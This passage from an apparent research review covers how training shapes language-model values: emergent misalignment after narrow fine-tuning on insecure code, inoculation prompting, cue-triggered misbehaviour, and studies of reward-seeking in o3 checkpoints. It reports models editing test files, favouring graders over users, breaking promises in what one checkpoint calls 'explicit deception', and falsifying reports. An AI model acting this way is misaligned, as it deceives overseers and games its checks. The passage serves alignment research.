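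Researchers at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in 2026 for two much larger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Versions with only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning behaved much like the finished models on tests of safety, misaligned choices and cheating. The team had not expected this and warned against assuming that other models would show the same result. As with the stances, the later stages may have put little pressure on the behaviours that the tests measured.

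Pretraining can also have effects that last through later training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and gave some of them extra documents about AI systems that behave well in high-stakes situations. All the models then went through identical further training. When prompted to give helpful, harmless and honest answers, the models trained with the extra documents chose the misaligned option in 9% of test scenarios, compared with 34% for the models trained without extra documents.

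This apparent persistence isn't evidence that the earliest lessons last longest. Models that saw such documents throughout chose the misaligned option 13.2% of the time. Models that saw about a tenth as many, all in the last 1% of the training before fine-tuning, chose it 15.2% of the time.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) also found, in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, that the earliest start was not always best. They added refusals and rewritten versions of harmful text to the pretraining data of 1.7-billion-parameter models, starting at the beginning, after 20% or after 60% of pretraining. With ordinary sampling, the two later starts produced the safest models, although an earlier start meant more safety data. After further fine-tuning on mathematics, the models given safety data from the beginning or after 20% did best.

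Two agents that do equally well on a test could forget different amounts during their next round of training, depending on what they learned early. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) found such a difference in small language models. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, they mixed text about music into the pretraining of some models, then trained every model on music until it stopped improving. All the models did about equally well, but after fine-tuning on chemistry, those with more early exposure had forgotten less about music. In a separate experiment that held the total amount of music text fixed, moving some of it into pretraining still reduced forgetting.

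A network can also retain information about when it learned something. *Fresh in memory* (2025) describes a language model that learned two sets of invented names in separate stages. After being trained to identify the stage for some of the names, the model was correct for 79.8% of the others, compared with 50% for guessing. The experiment doesn't show that models use this information unprompted.

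### Whether larger models escape their early training

If early learning interferes with later learning mainly because a network lacks capacity, the effect should shrink as networks grow. Harwani and Zheng (2026) tested this in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, where they define primacy bias as the extent to which early data impairs a model's ability to learn later data.

In the image experiments, some networks first learned random labels for pictures and then trained mostly on the correct ones. Others had the correct labels from the start. Small networks that began with random labels never caught up, even after four times as many updates in the second phase as in the first. The largest networks were almost equally accurate whichever labels came first. Small networks also reused more of the units that had been most active on the random labels, which suggests that larger networks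 can build new solutions in parts that early training has hardly used.

The language model results are less reassuring. Harwani and Zheng trained models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters, giving the larger ones more data. At every size, models that spent the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish ended up worse at predicting English than models that began with English. Order wasn't the only difference, since the models that began with English also saw more than twice as much of it in total, although the paper reports that each half was long enough for training to largely level off. Size may therefore help only when a model has more capacity than its data requires, and developers usually train larger models on more data.

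These experiments measured how well a model learned later material, not what it valued. The closest parallel in the mazes is inhibition. If the image results extend to values, a larger agent trained on a red cross and then a red diamond might learn to value diamonds more fully. It could still keep its old preference for crosses, because a second stage without crosses would create no pressure to remove it.

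## Language models fine-tuned on narrow misconduct

The maze agents started with random weights, so everything they valued came from their two rounds of training. Before fine-tuning, a language model is pretrained on text by scientists, teachers, con artists and novelists who write villains, and it can write like any of them. Its developers then make one character, a helpful assistant, the default. After that, a small change to the weights may be enough to change which character the model plays.

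A simplified model shows what a local search would do. Suppose the network answers a prompt x by picking a character c and then writing an answer y as that character would:

P(y | x) = Σ_c P(c | x) · P(y | x, c)

Suppose also that each character has a score, a_c, and that P(c | x) is proportional to the exponential of the score. One gradient step towards a training answer y then changes each score by

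Δa_c = η [P(c | x, y) − P(c | x)]

where η is the learning rate. A character gains if the answer makes it a likelier author than it was before.

In an example with invented figures, the helpful assistant has a probability of 0.99 and puts a security flaw into its code 2% of the time, while a malicious character has a probability of 0.01 and does so 80% of the time. Given a flawed program, the chance that the malicious character wrote it is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.0198), or about 0.29. Training on that program raises the malicious character's score by 0.28η, which makes all its other habits more likely too, although the training example contained only code.

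Training could instead leave the characters unchanged and teach the helpful assistant one bad coding habit. Both changes fit the examples equally well, so the outcome depends on inductive bias, as with the coin and the right-hand wall.

### Insecure code

The best-known test of this is *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Every training answer consisted only of code, with a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention. After fine-tuning, the model wrote insecure code on new tasks more than 80% of the time.

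The fine-tuned GPT-4o also changed in ways that had nothing to do with code. Betley and colleagues asked it eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model grade the answers. About 20% were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. Some answers said AIs should enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology or gave dangerous advice. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

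Three comparisons help explain why training on insecure code made models broadly misaligned. Models trained on secure code did not show this effect. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did not show it either, whereas the insecure-code models mostly kept refusing such requests. In the most informative comparison, the training answers contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class, and the broad misalignment did not appear. In the simplified model, a helpful assistant would write flawed code for a teacher about as readily as a malicious one would, so the code gives no evidence about which of them wrote it, and training on it pushes the language model toward neither.

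The training data need not look harmful. The team instructed a model to be evil, had it generate 14,927 number sequences, and then removed the instruction from the training data. The sequences often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. GPT-4o models trained on them also gave misaligned answers, mostly when the question had the same format as the training data.

Versions of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct fine-tuned on secure and insecure code differed in their coding before about step 40, but in their alignment only after it. A developer could have stopped training before the misalignment began, but the model's coding skill was still improving then, so it would not have fully learned the task.

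It is less clear whether any of this amounts to a value. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and, unlike goal misgeneralisation, not directed at a goal. A model that praises dictators in one answer and recommends an overdose in another may not be pursuing any outcome.

### Looking for a narrower solution

A model could lower its training loss by learning only to write insecure code. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Anna Soligo and others, which found that this narrow solution was less stable than a broad one and harder for training to reach. Zhang's team tested whether a different path through training would reach a better solution.

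Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was trained on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules. Some schedules lowered the rate smoothly, while others raised it again at intervals, which can move the weights from one minimum to another. The runs were then compared to look for pairs in which one run had both a lower training loss and better behaviour on unrelated questions.

The differences were small, at most about 2 points on a 100-point scale across 320 questions about harmful behaviour and about 4 points across 200 everyday questions. The 24 questions from the original research did show a gap of 16 or 17 points, but this probably reflects how few questions there were, as the gaps shrank steadily when the team added more. How badly a run behaved elsewhere depended mostly on how well it had learned the bad advice.

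This is mild evidence against strong path dependence within a single round of training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that every run may have ended in the same minimum, in which case the experiment provides little evidence about what other minima would be like. They varied the schedules for only one model and one dataset, and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and freezes the rest.

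The starting model predicted the outcome better than the training schedule did. The network's internal activity on each test question before the narrow fine-tuning predicted how harmful its answers would be afterwards, explaining 20–50% of the variation between questions. Questions whose activity overlapped more with that of the training prompts also tended to shift in a more similar direction. A local search should behave this way, because changing weights affects everything that uses them.

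A malicious character explains one of their results less well. When they trained on real chemistry answers from an online forum, even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though less than the most downvoted ones. Some of the misalignment may therefore come from forgetting, where new training overwrites the earlier safety training regardless of what sort of person the examples suggest.

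### Overlapping features

There is also an explanation that needs no characters. A network represents many more concepts than it has neurons, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. Let d_t be the direction for the behaviour in the training data and d_h the direction for some harmful behaviour, both of length one. If fine-tuning moves the network's activity by an amount ε along d_t, its activity along d_h changes by

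ε (d_t · d_h) = ε cos θ

where θ is the angle between them. With a cosine of 0.2, a push of 10 on the trained behaviour gives the harmful one a push of 2, though no example asked for it.

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, derive an account of this kind from the gradient and test it on five models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into features that each respond to only a few kinds of input. Features tied to data that causes emergent misalignment were closer to harmful features than features tied to harmless data were. When the team removed the training examples nearest to toxic features, misalignment fell by 34.5%, more than when they removed random examples or examples that a language model had identified as harmful.

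The two explanations are compatible. OpenAI researchers had already found a "toxic persona" feature that training on insecure code strengthens, and overlap may be why. But only the overlap explanation gives forecasters something to measure before training starts.

### Blocking the usual route

If a few features carry the misbehaviour, holding them still during training should prevent it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they fine-tuned to give bad financial advice. They first found 20 features in the 20th of the network's 32 layers that worked in both directions: pushing on them made the original model misbehave, and pushing the other way repaired the fine-tuned one. Then they trained again from the original model with an added penalty. For a feature that misalignment strengthens, the penalty is

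λ · max(0, z − z₀)²

where z is the feature's activity, z₀ is its activity in the original model on the same text, and λ sets the strength. The penalty is zero unless training pushes the feature past its original level in the harmful direction.

Without the penalty, 40% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. A very strong penalty reduced this to 2.8%, but 12% of answers became incoherent. Freezing the layers after the 20th reduced misalignment by a similar amount, from 38% to 3%, with little loss of coherence. The models still learned to give bad financial advice. The same 20 features also worked when the team trained on bad advice about health, law, careers and other subjects.

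When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, the misbehaviour gradually came back, even under strong penalties. It also came back when they froze the later layers, so changes to those layers were not needed to get around the block. Replacing the activity at layer 20 with the original model's activity removed the misbehaviour again. A new search found other features in the same layer that could produce misalignment, and blocking those as well kept the rate of misbehaviour lower. Ustaomeroglu and Qu conclude that training had probably changed the earlier layers to produce the misbehaviour through other features.

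Nothing in the data rewarded bad behaviour outside finance, so its return suggests that broad change was still an easy way to lower the loss after the easiest way had been penalised. This is a small example of the argument from high dimensions, which is that when one downhill direction is penalised, gradient descent may find another, given enough steps. A block that works for one pass through the data therefore gives developers only weak evidence that it will last for ten.

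### Response length and the trouble with a single score

Some reported features of emergent misalignment have turned out to be fragile. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first round misaligned the model, as expected. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign it, and the second round of risky advice then had little effect. The model appeared to have become lastingly resistant to the risky advice, which would be an example of path dependence.

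But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again, and the apparently rapid recovery largely disappeared. Response length therefore explains much of the recovery, but not the original misalignment, which they reproduced. They also did not confirm an earlier report that the added weights change direction sharply when misalignment sets in. Their runs showed one such change at around step 200, but the model's behaviour did not change then.

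The standard eight questions are another weakness, because they reduce everything a model does to one rate. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a benchmark that scores eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous content. It leaves out test items from the subject of the fine-tuning data and tracks whether the model has simply become less capable. If a model shows a behaviour at rate r before fine-tuning and r′ after it, the shift is

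Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 50% to 70% therefore counts as 0.4, since it uses up 0.2 of the 0.5 that was left.

The team fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets, giving 104 combinations. The rate of misaligned answers to the eight standard questions was a good measure of how much a model had changed overall, but it didn't reliably show which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour, most often deception. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the standard questions but raised discrimination by 0.18.

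Different kinds of bad data seem to strengthen different characters, or different bundles of habits. If bad data always strengthened the same villainous character, models with the same overall rate of misbehavior should misbehave in roughly the same ways, but they don't.

The size of the shift also varies widely between models. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Ministral's shift may partly reflect lost ability, since it also did almost 7 points worse on capability tests. Qwen3.8-27B may have shifted so little because of its unusual design, in which LoRA reached the attention weights in only 16 of 64 layers. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination once, so some of the smaller differences could be chance. Versions trained on the same prompts with good answers hardly shifted, which suggests that forgetting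 alone causes little of the effect in their experiments.

### The same behaviour with permission

The comparison in which a teacher asked for flawed code suggests a remedy. If misconduct changes a model's character because nobody requested it, a developer can request it in the training prompts. This is inoculation prompting, described earlier for the coding agent with faulty tests. Two groups published experiments on it in October 2025. They trained models on the same answers as before, but added a request for the unwanted behaviour to the prompts, then tested the models without that request.

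In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinarily the model picks up both habits. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model kept the Spanish and dropped the capitals.

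The same method reduced emergent misalignment. Models trained with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of the insecure-code examples still wrote insecure code but almost never gave misaligned answers to other questions. Training on a dataset of harmless but odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, somehow causes misalignment too, and the instruction also worked there.

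Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, which leaves less pressure on the model to change its general behavior. The simplified model gives the same result. If the instruction raises the probability of the malicious character from 0.01 to 0.99 before the answer begins, the flawed code then raises it only to about 0.9998, so the push falls from 0.28η to 0.01η.

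The meaning of the instruction matters. An instruction about writing code that did not mention flaws gave no protection, though it was worded much like one that worked. In Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, unrelated instructions such as "Answer in English" also did badly. That group trained models on four kinds of flawed data, including programs written only to pass the visible test. Instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training usually gave more protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases tested.

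The account based on surprise is incomplete, because some results don't fit it. Putting an example of cheating in the prompt did not make one model cheat before fine-tuning, yet it protected that model well. In another test, changing "Behave" to "Respond" in an instruction to behave as if the user's solution was correct made the instruction much less effective.

Even so, the basic result shows that a model's values can't be predicted only from which behaviour training strengthens. The answers are the same with and without the instruction, so this method would predict the same model in both cases. The models differ because the update depends on what the network was already computing when it produced or predicted the answer, including its interpretation of what the user wanted. This supports both Turner's view that training strengthens particular computations and Mallen's point that permission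 lets a model that follows instructions earn full reward.

Tan and colleagues tested the role of this reading more directly. They first taught a model to associate "You are Alice" with capital letters and "You are Bob" with Spanish. They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals under one name or the other. Using Bob blocked the learning of Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction did, although the name has no link to Spanish outside the experiment. Using Alice had a weaker effect on the learning of capitals. A newly trained association can therefore change what a model learns from later training, but not reliably.

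### Reward hacking in production training

All these experiments used supervised fine-tuning on selected examples. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) similarly found that models that learned reward hacking through reinforcement learning in a realistic production setting also became more broadly misaligned.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises the Anthropic team's attempts to repair the models. Safety training on chat conversations removed the misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent. Inoculation prompting worked better, reducing the misalignment by 75–90%, and Anthropic began using it to train its Claude models.

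*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduces both results in a simple open-source environment. Learning to hack the reward made models more misaligned, and an instruction permitting the hacking reduced the effect. The researchers then tried to get the same protection without an instruction by first training the model on synthetic documents meant to give it a suitable belief. Behavioural tests suggested that the model had acquired the belief, but the misalignment spread anyway. Adding the instruction to the same model still helped.

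That result narrows the claim about how a model interprets its task. A belief that a model can express when asked may not be active while it is writing a hack, whereas an instruction in the prompt is always in its input. If updates depend on the computations running at that moment, we should expect only the instruction to help reliably. The experiment doesn't prove this, since the documents may have failed for other reasons, and training on them made the model somewhat more misaligned from the start.

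### Misbehaviour tied to cues

Dubiński and colleagues found that part of what inoculation does is teach the model to misbehave whenever it sees the instruction, and that other common remedies have the same problem.

In the simplified model, let the malicious character's score be b + vk, where k is 1 if the prompt contains a cue from the bad training data, such as a code template, and 0 if it doesn't. The bad examples all contain the cue, so training on them raises both b and v. Harmless chat examples don't contain it, so training on them lowers b and leaves v unchanged. After training on a mixture of the two, the language model behaves well in ordinary conversation and badly when the cue appears.

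The experiments fit this closely:

| Training | Cue in the test prompt | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | Request to answer as a Python string | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 harmless chats | Request to answer as a Python string | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users requested for teaching | Statement that the answer is for a class | Near zero | 7.1% |

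The last row revises the earlier finding that a legitimate request prevents the problem. Such a request prevented misaligned answers to plain questions, but GPT-4.1 still sometimes misbehaved when a prompt mentioned teaching. GPT-4o showed almost none of this. The misconduct that a cue triggers also extends beyond code. For example, the class prompt led one model to say that women belong in the kitchen.

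After inoculation, a model given the inoculation instruction could show the unwanted behavior more often than a model trained without inoculation. In one test, the training data included 90 harmless personal facts that together match Adolf Hitler, all in a distinctive format. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used that format. After training under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", it almost never did so in most runs. But when the researchers put the instruction back, it did so nearly every time. The instructions "When roleplaying, be funny!" and "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could also trigger this behavior, although the second means the opposite of the original instruction while sharing most of its words.

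Developers can test for such cues if they know about the bad data, but otherwise they are unlikely to guess them, and a clean result on standard questions would be misleading. Still, the remedies often removed misbehaviour in ordinary use, and even 10,000 harmless chats brought the rate with the cue down to less than one answer in 200.

Including written reasoning in the training data may also reduce misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an instruction that allowed them. When the training answers came from a model that did not reason first, the trained model later gave misaligned responses to the instruction 18.4% of the time. When they came from a model that did reason first, the rate was 6.3% if the researchers deleted the reasoning and 3.1% if they kept it. Reasoning such as "the user wants a wrong answer" may act as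 further permission, though most of the improvement occurred even with the reasoning deleted.

### Does reinforcement learning stay closer to the starting model?

Anthropic's models generated their own answers during reinforcement learning, while most of the inoculation experiments trained models on answers from other sources. This difference could matter because Shenfeld and colleagues argue in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning on a model's own answers causes less forgetting than supervised training and tends towards the policy closest to the original model among those that solve the task.

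Their measure of closeness is KL divergence. In the earlier example, a model gives two correct answers with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. If training only discards the wrong answers, the new policy's KL divergence from the old one is log(1/0.4), or 0.92. Supervised training on a dataset that always uses the rarer correct answer gives a divergence of log(1/0.1), or 2.30, although both new policies are always right. A model trained on supervised examples can end up close to the original or far from it, depending on who wrote the examples.

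Closeness doesn't guarantee good character, however. Discarding the original policy's failures also changes the mix of characters:

P(c | success) = P(c) · P(success | c) / P(success)

Suppose a faulty grader passes only programs that cheat, and the two characters cheat as often as they wrote flawed code in the first example. The malicious character's share then rises from 1% to 29%, even though no other policy that always passes is closer to the original than the resulting one. If the prompt permits cheating and both characters cheat equally often, the malicious character's share stays at 1%. The effect of inoculation is consistent with the theorem about the closest policy, because permission changes which policy is closest. This calculation treats the characters as fixed and separate, but those in a real network probably aren't.

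Dubiński and colleagues approximated such training. They had GPT-4.1 write wrong trivia answers under a permissive instruction, discarded every answer containing a word that began with "a" so that the model would have something to learn, and trained it on the rest. When they later repeated the instruction, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Similar or opposite instructions no longer had any effect. Training on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. The researchers did not run full reinforcement learning.

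## Whether reinforcement learning made OpenAI's o3 favour its grader

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 went through full reinforcement learning, and OpenAI kept checkpoints, or copies of the weights saved at different points in training. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI to find out whether this training had made the model favour its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The checkpoints it studies come from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training, so they are not the publicly released o3.

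The researchers call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a set of tests, a reward model or, in deployment, a monitor. Turner used a stricter standard in his 2022 dispute with Christiano, requiring an agent to choose reward over finishing the task. The researchers' definition still excludes the boat that circles in a lagoon for points, because the boat has no concept of a grader.

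### Why good behaviour hides the motive

A model whose goal is to give users working code and a model whose goal is to pass its tests will write the same function whenever the tests are right. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a few training levels separated two goals that had also led to the same behavior, but a similar change doesn't work against a reward-seeker. If developers add tasks where the tests and the users' wishes differ, the reward still depends on the tests, so a model that correctly predicts its grader loses no reward.

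Reading o3's reasoning helps only a little in determining whether it favours its grader. In tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints discussed graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. In one case, the user asked for an odd number, but data attached to the request showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The late checkpoint noticed the conflict and decided to ignore the user. Often, though, the written reasoning doesn't lead clearly to the final action. A model can also think about its grader without mentioning it in writing. Anthropic's monitors found signs of this inside Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5% of sampled training episodes.

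Researchers also can't rely on telling the model in a prompt what the grader wants and seeing what it does, because a capable model may suspect a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users over the grader because graders would reward that choice. Its answer would have looked like loyalty to users even though it was trying to please the grader.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues instead changed the model's beliefs before testing it. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented news articles, manuals, memos and papers that treat a claim as true. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never showed an AI system acting on this information, so the model couldn't learn the behaviour by imitation.

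Their first attempts, which instilled only one preference at a time, failed. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about an invented EU law that required list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python. The model started to write list comprehensions, but its reasoning showed it had concluded that OpenAI's leadership must want to comply with the law. Similarly, a model that learns that its grader likes list comprehensions might infer that users like them too, and write them for the users' sake.

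The solution was to instil two opposing preferences at once. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and that users prefer ordinary for-loops. A second copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of answers that use comprehensions, the gap between the copies is

R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

The gap is positive if the model sides with the grader and negative if it sides with users. A fixed habit of writing comprehensions affects both copies about equally, so it cancels out. Fixed coding habits therefore could not produce what the method detects, because the model has to change its style to suit a preference it has only just learned.

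The team used three choices of style: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and whether code should catch errors or stop when one occurs. They paired the grader with users, with OpenAI's leadership and with EU law, which was the control because a coding model has little reason to care about it. Each copy trained on about 9,200 documents, half for each side, with the same amount of text on both.

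A gap in percentage points understates the effect when a rate is already close to 0% or 100%, so the researchers usually report a gap in log-odds:

Δ = log[R₁ / (1 − R₁)] − log[R₂ / (1 − R₂)]

Here R₁ and R₂ are the rates in the two copies. A Δ of 1 means the odds of the behaviour are about 2.7 times as high in the first copy as in the second.

### Models with known targets

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues made three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and trained each to please a different authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. They first instructed the model to act for one authority in tasks where the three disagreed, and kept the runs in which it did so. They then rewrote its reasoning so that pleasing the authority appeared to be the model's own goal, and trained on the result. When asked directly what they optimised for, the grader version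 named its target 99% of the time, the leadership version 94% and the user version 82%.

On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target for all three versions. For example, swapping the grader's and users' preferences changed the grader version's rate of comprehensions by 81 percentage points. On the other three coding tests, the method still worked for the grader and leadership versions, but the user version slightly favoured the grader's preferences on average.

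The researchers attribute this to the user version rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and the user version had learned its target least well. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the result. The user version had still moved towards users compared with the original model, so the method seems better at detecting a change in a model than at establishing which authority it favours most. One authority's documents might also be more convincing than another's, but every checkpoint trained on the same documents, so such a difference can't easily explain why later checkpoints respond differently.

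These versions are an easy test in one respect, because they learned from a fairly small set of examples to reason explicitly about pleasing someone. A motive that developed over a long reinforcement learning run could be less obvious.

### The trend during o3's training

The o3 experiment used four checkpoints, from early to late in the run. The team trained 36 copies of each, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of authorities and both directions. They then tested the copies on 14 coding evaluations, four of which were also used on gpt-oss-120b. The other ten put a small programming task inside a dilemma, such as whether to falsify a compliance report or disable a monitor, but the researchers scored only the coding style on these ten.

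Averaged over the 14 evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the documents set the grader against users, leadership or EU law. The estimated probability of growth was 1.000 for each of these three pairings. The gaps between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little.

The effect was clear on short Python problems and on a test about promises. On standard programming exercises and a test that combined code with ethical dilemmas, the gap grew for some pairings but was uncertain or slightly negative for others. The researchers don't know why the effect varied by task. The second two tasks may bring out less reward-seeking, or the model may be less likely to recall the documents while working on them.

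The rise might also occur because later checkpoints are better at absorbing documents. The flat results for the other pairings don't fully exclude this. If a model always favoured the grader but was indifferent between users and leadership, better absorption would widen the gap for the grader and leave the gap between users and leadership at zero. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation and several others, including longer reasoning in later checkpoints, and found that none adequately accounted for the rise.

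Most of the measurements come from a single fine-tuned copy per condition, so chance differences between training runs can also affect the results. The team repeated one condition five times on a smaller model, using an earlier version of the method, and the rates stayed within 6 points of each other. But any two of those runs shared more than 80% of their documents, so fully independent runs would probably vary more.

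Christiano's argument predicts this rise, which also fits the expectation that training on many different graders will favour one general motive over many specific ones. The o3 results don't directly show that thinking about the grader raised the model's reward. Højmark and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Claude Fable 5. When Anthropic suppressed that model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. If thoughts about the grader help a model earn reward, policy gradient can reinforce them.

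### Promises and falsified reports

Preferring the grader's quotation marks is harmless, so the team repeated the experiment with a choice between honesty and finishing the task. They taught one copy of each checkpoint that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. They taught the other copy the reverse.

In the test, the model needs a file-editing tool to complete a coding assignment. To get the permissions it needs, it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. It can then keep the promise and fail the task, or break the promise and finish. Each rate below comes from about 300 attempts, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

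| Checkpoint | Broke promise when grader rewarded completion | Broke promise when grader rewarded honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | About 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | About 68 |

The late checkpoint mostly acted against the leadership's wishes in both conditions, breaking its promise when leadership wanted honesty and keeping it when leadership wanted the task done. Neither a general eagerness to finish tasks nor a general respect for authority can explain this result.

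In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It considered admitting that it couldn't complete the task, but reasoned that the tests would then fail and the grader would mark it down. It decided to promise that it would never use the tool, and then to use it anyway, and in its reasoning it called this "explicit deception". The researchers selected this transcript for its clarity, so it doesn't show how often the model reasoned this way.

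The percentages don't show how often o3 normally breaks promises. Before seeing the documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it did when it believed that the grader rewarded completion, but both copies of the early checkpoint broke promises much less often than before. The documents probably made honesty more prominent in general, which lowered both rates. They also described situations similar to the test, so the model didn't have to apply its new belief to anything very different.

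A second test measured whether the model would falsify figures in a regulatory report to avoid a bad outcome. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one. The result is therefore less likely to depend on a quirk of the promise test, although it still comes from one training run of one model.

### After training to cheat

Højmark and colleagues could also try to tell whether a model that cheats on tests has learned a few narrow tricks or a general aim of scoring well. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes both possibilities.

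Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models it had trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. On short Python tasks where the choice was between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheated. In Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, the gap rose from 2 points to 15.

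The documents never mentioned editing test files, and a few tricks for passing tests wouldn't make a model change its coding style to match a newly learned preference. The large rise in gpt-oss-120b is therefore good evidence that training to cheat had also strengthened a more general concern with the grader. The evidence for Kimi is weaker. In some of the promise tests, Kimi favoured the other authorities over the grader, though those estimates were very uncertain.

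The result matches Redwood's earlier impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster than Kimi and reasoned about it more openly, which supports the method. The two models had learned the same kind of cheating but differed greatly in how much they responded to the grader, so a forecaster who knew only what the training rewarded would not have predicted the difference. Part of the difference may come from the documents, which were about OpenAI's grader and leadership and may have been less relevant to a model from another company.

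### A final goal or a means to one

A schemer also does what it believes the grader rewards, so the method finds the same positive gap for it as for a model that wants reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues state that their definition covers both. The two would behave differently once grades could no longer affect anything the schemer cared about. OpenAI has published an excerpt in which a model taking a survey about seeking power reasoned that "we only care about grade for this conversation". That sounds more like a wish for reward than a long-term plan, but it is weak evidence because it is one sentence from a model that also speculates about what its testers want to see.

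The gap might also partly reflect which preferences the model recalls. In one example, the late checkpoint used single quotation marks after recalling that the grader liked them, but never recalled that leadership preferred double ones. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks could have made the model more likely to recall graders when it writes code, without making it favour them more when it recalls both preferences. The transcript about the broken promise is a counterexample, since the model recalled both there. The two effects are still hard to separate, and for most practical purposes a developer would worry about either.

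This is part of a wider problem with synthetic documents. Højmark and colleagues found, much as in *Shallow Beliefs*, that models could often state a new belief when asked but then fail to use it in a task. They had to adjust their documents and training many times to get reliable effects. If the method finds no gap in a new model, the model may not be reward-seeking, or the documents may not have worked. A more capable model might also realise that someone has altered its beliefs.

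Safety training could reduce the tendency, and these checkpoints had received none. But OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b to the public after safety training, and the model already tended to favour the grader before Redwood trained it to cheat. Højmark and colleagues worry that a reward-seeking model could respond to safety training by learning what the graders of safety tests reward, without changing its motive. OpenAI notes that a model whose good behaviour depends on believing it is being monitored would not behave well without that belief.

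### A penalty on written reasoning

A mistake at Google shows how training can change what a model writes about its motives without improving what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often the reasoning used terms related to hacking, fell by 61%. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

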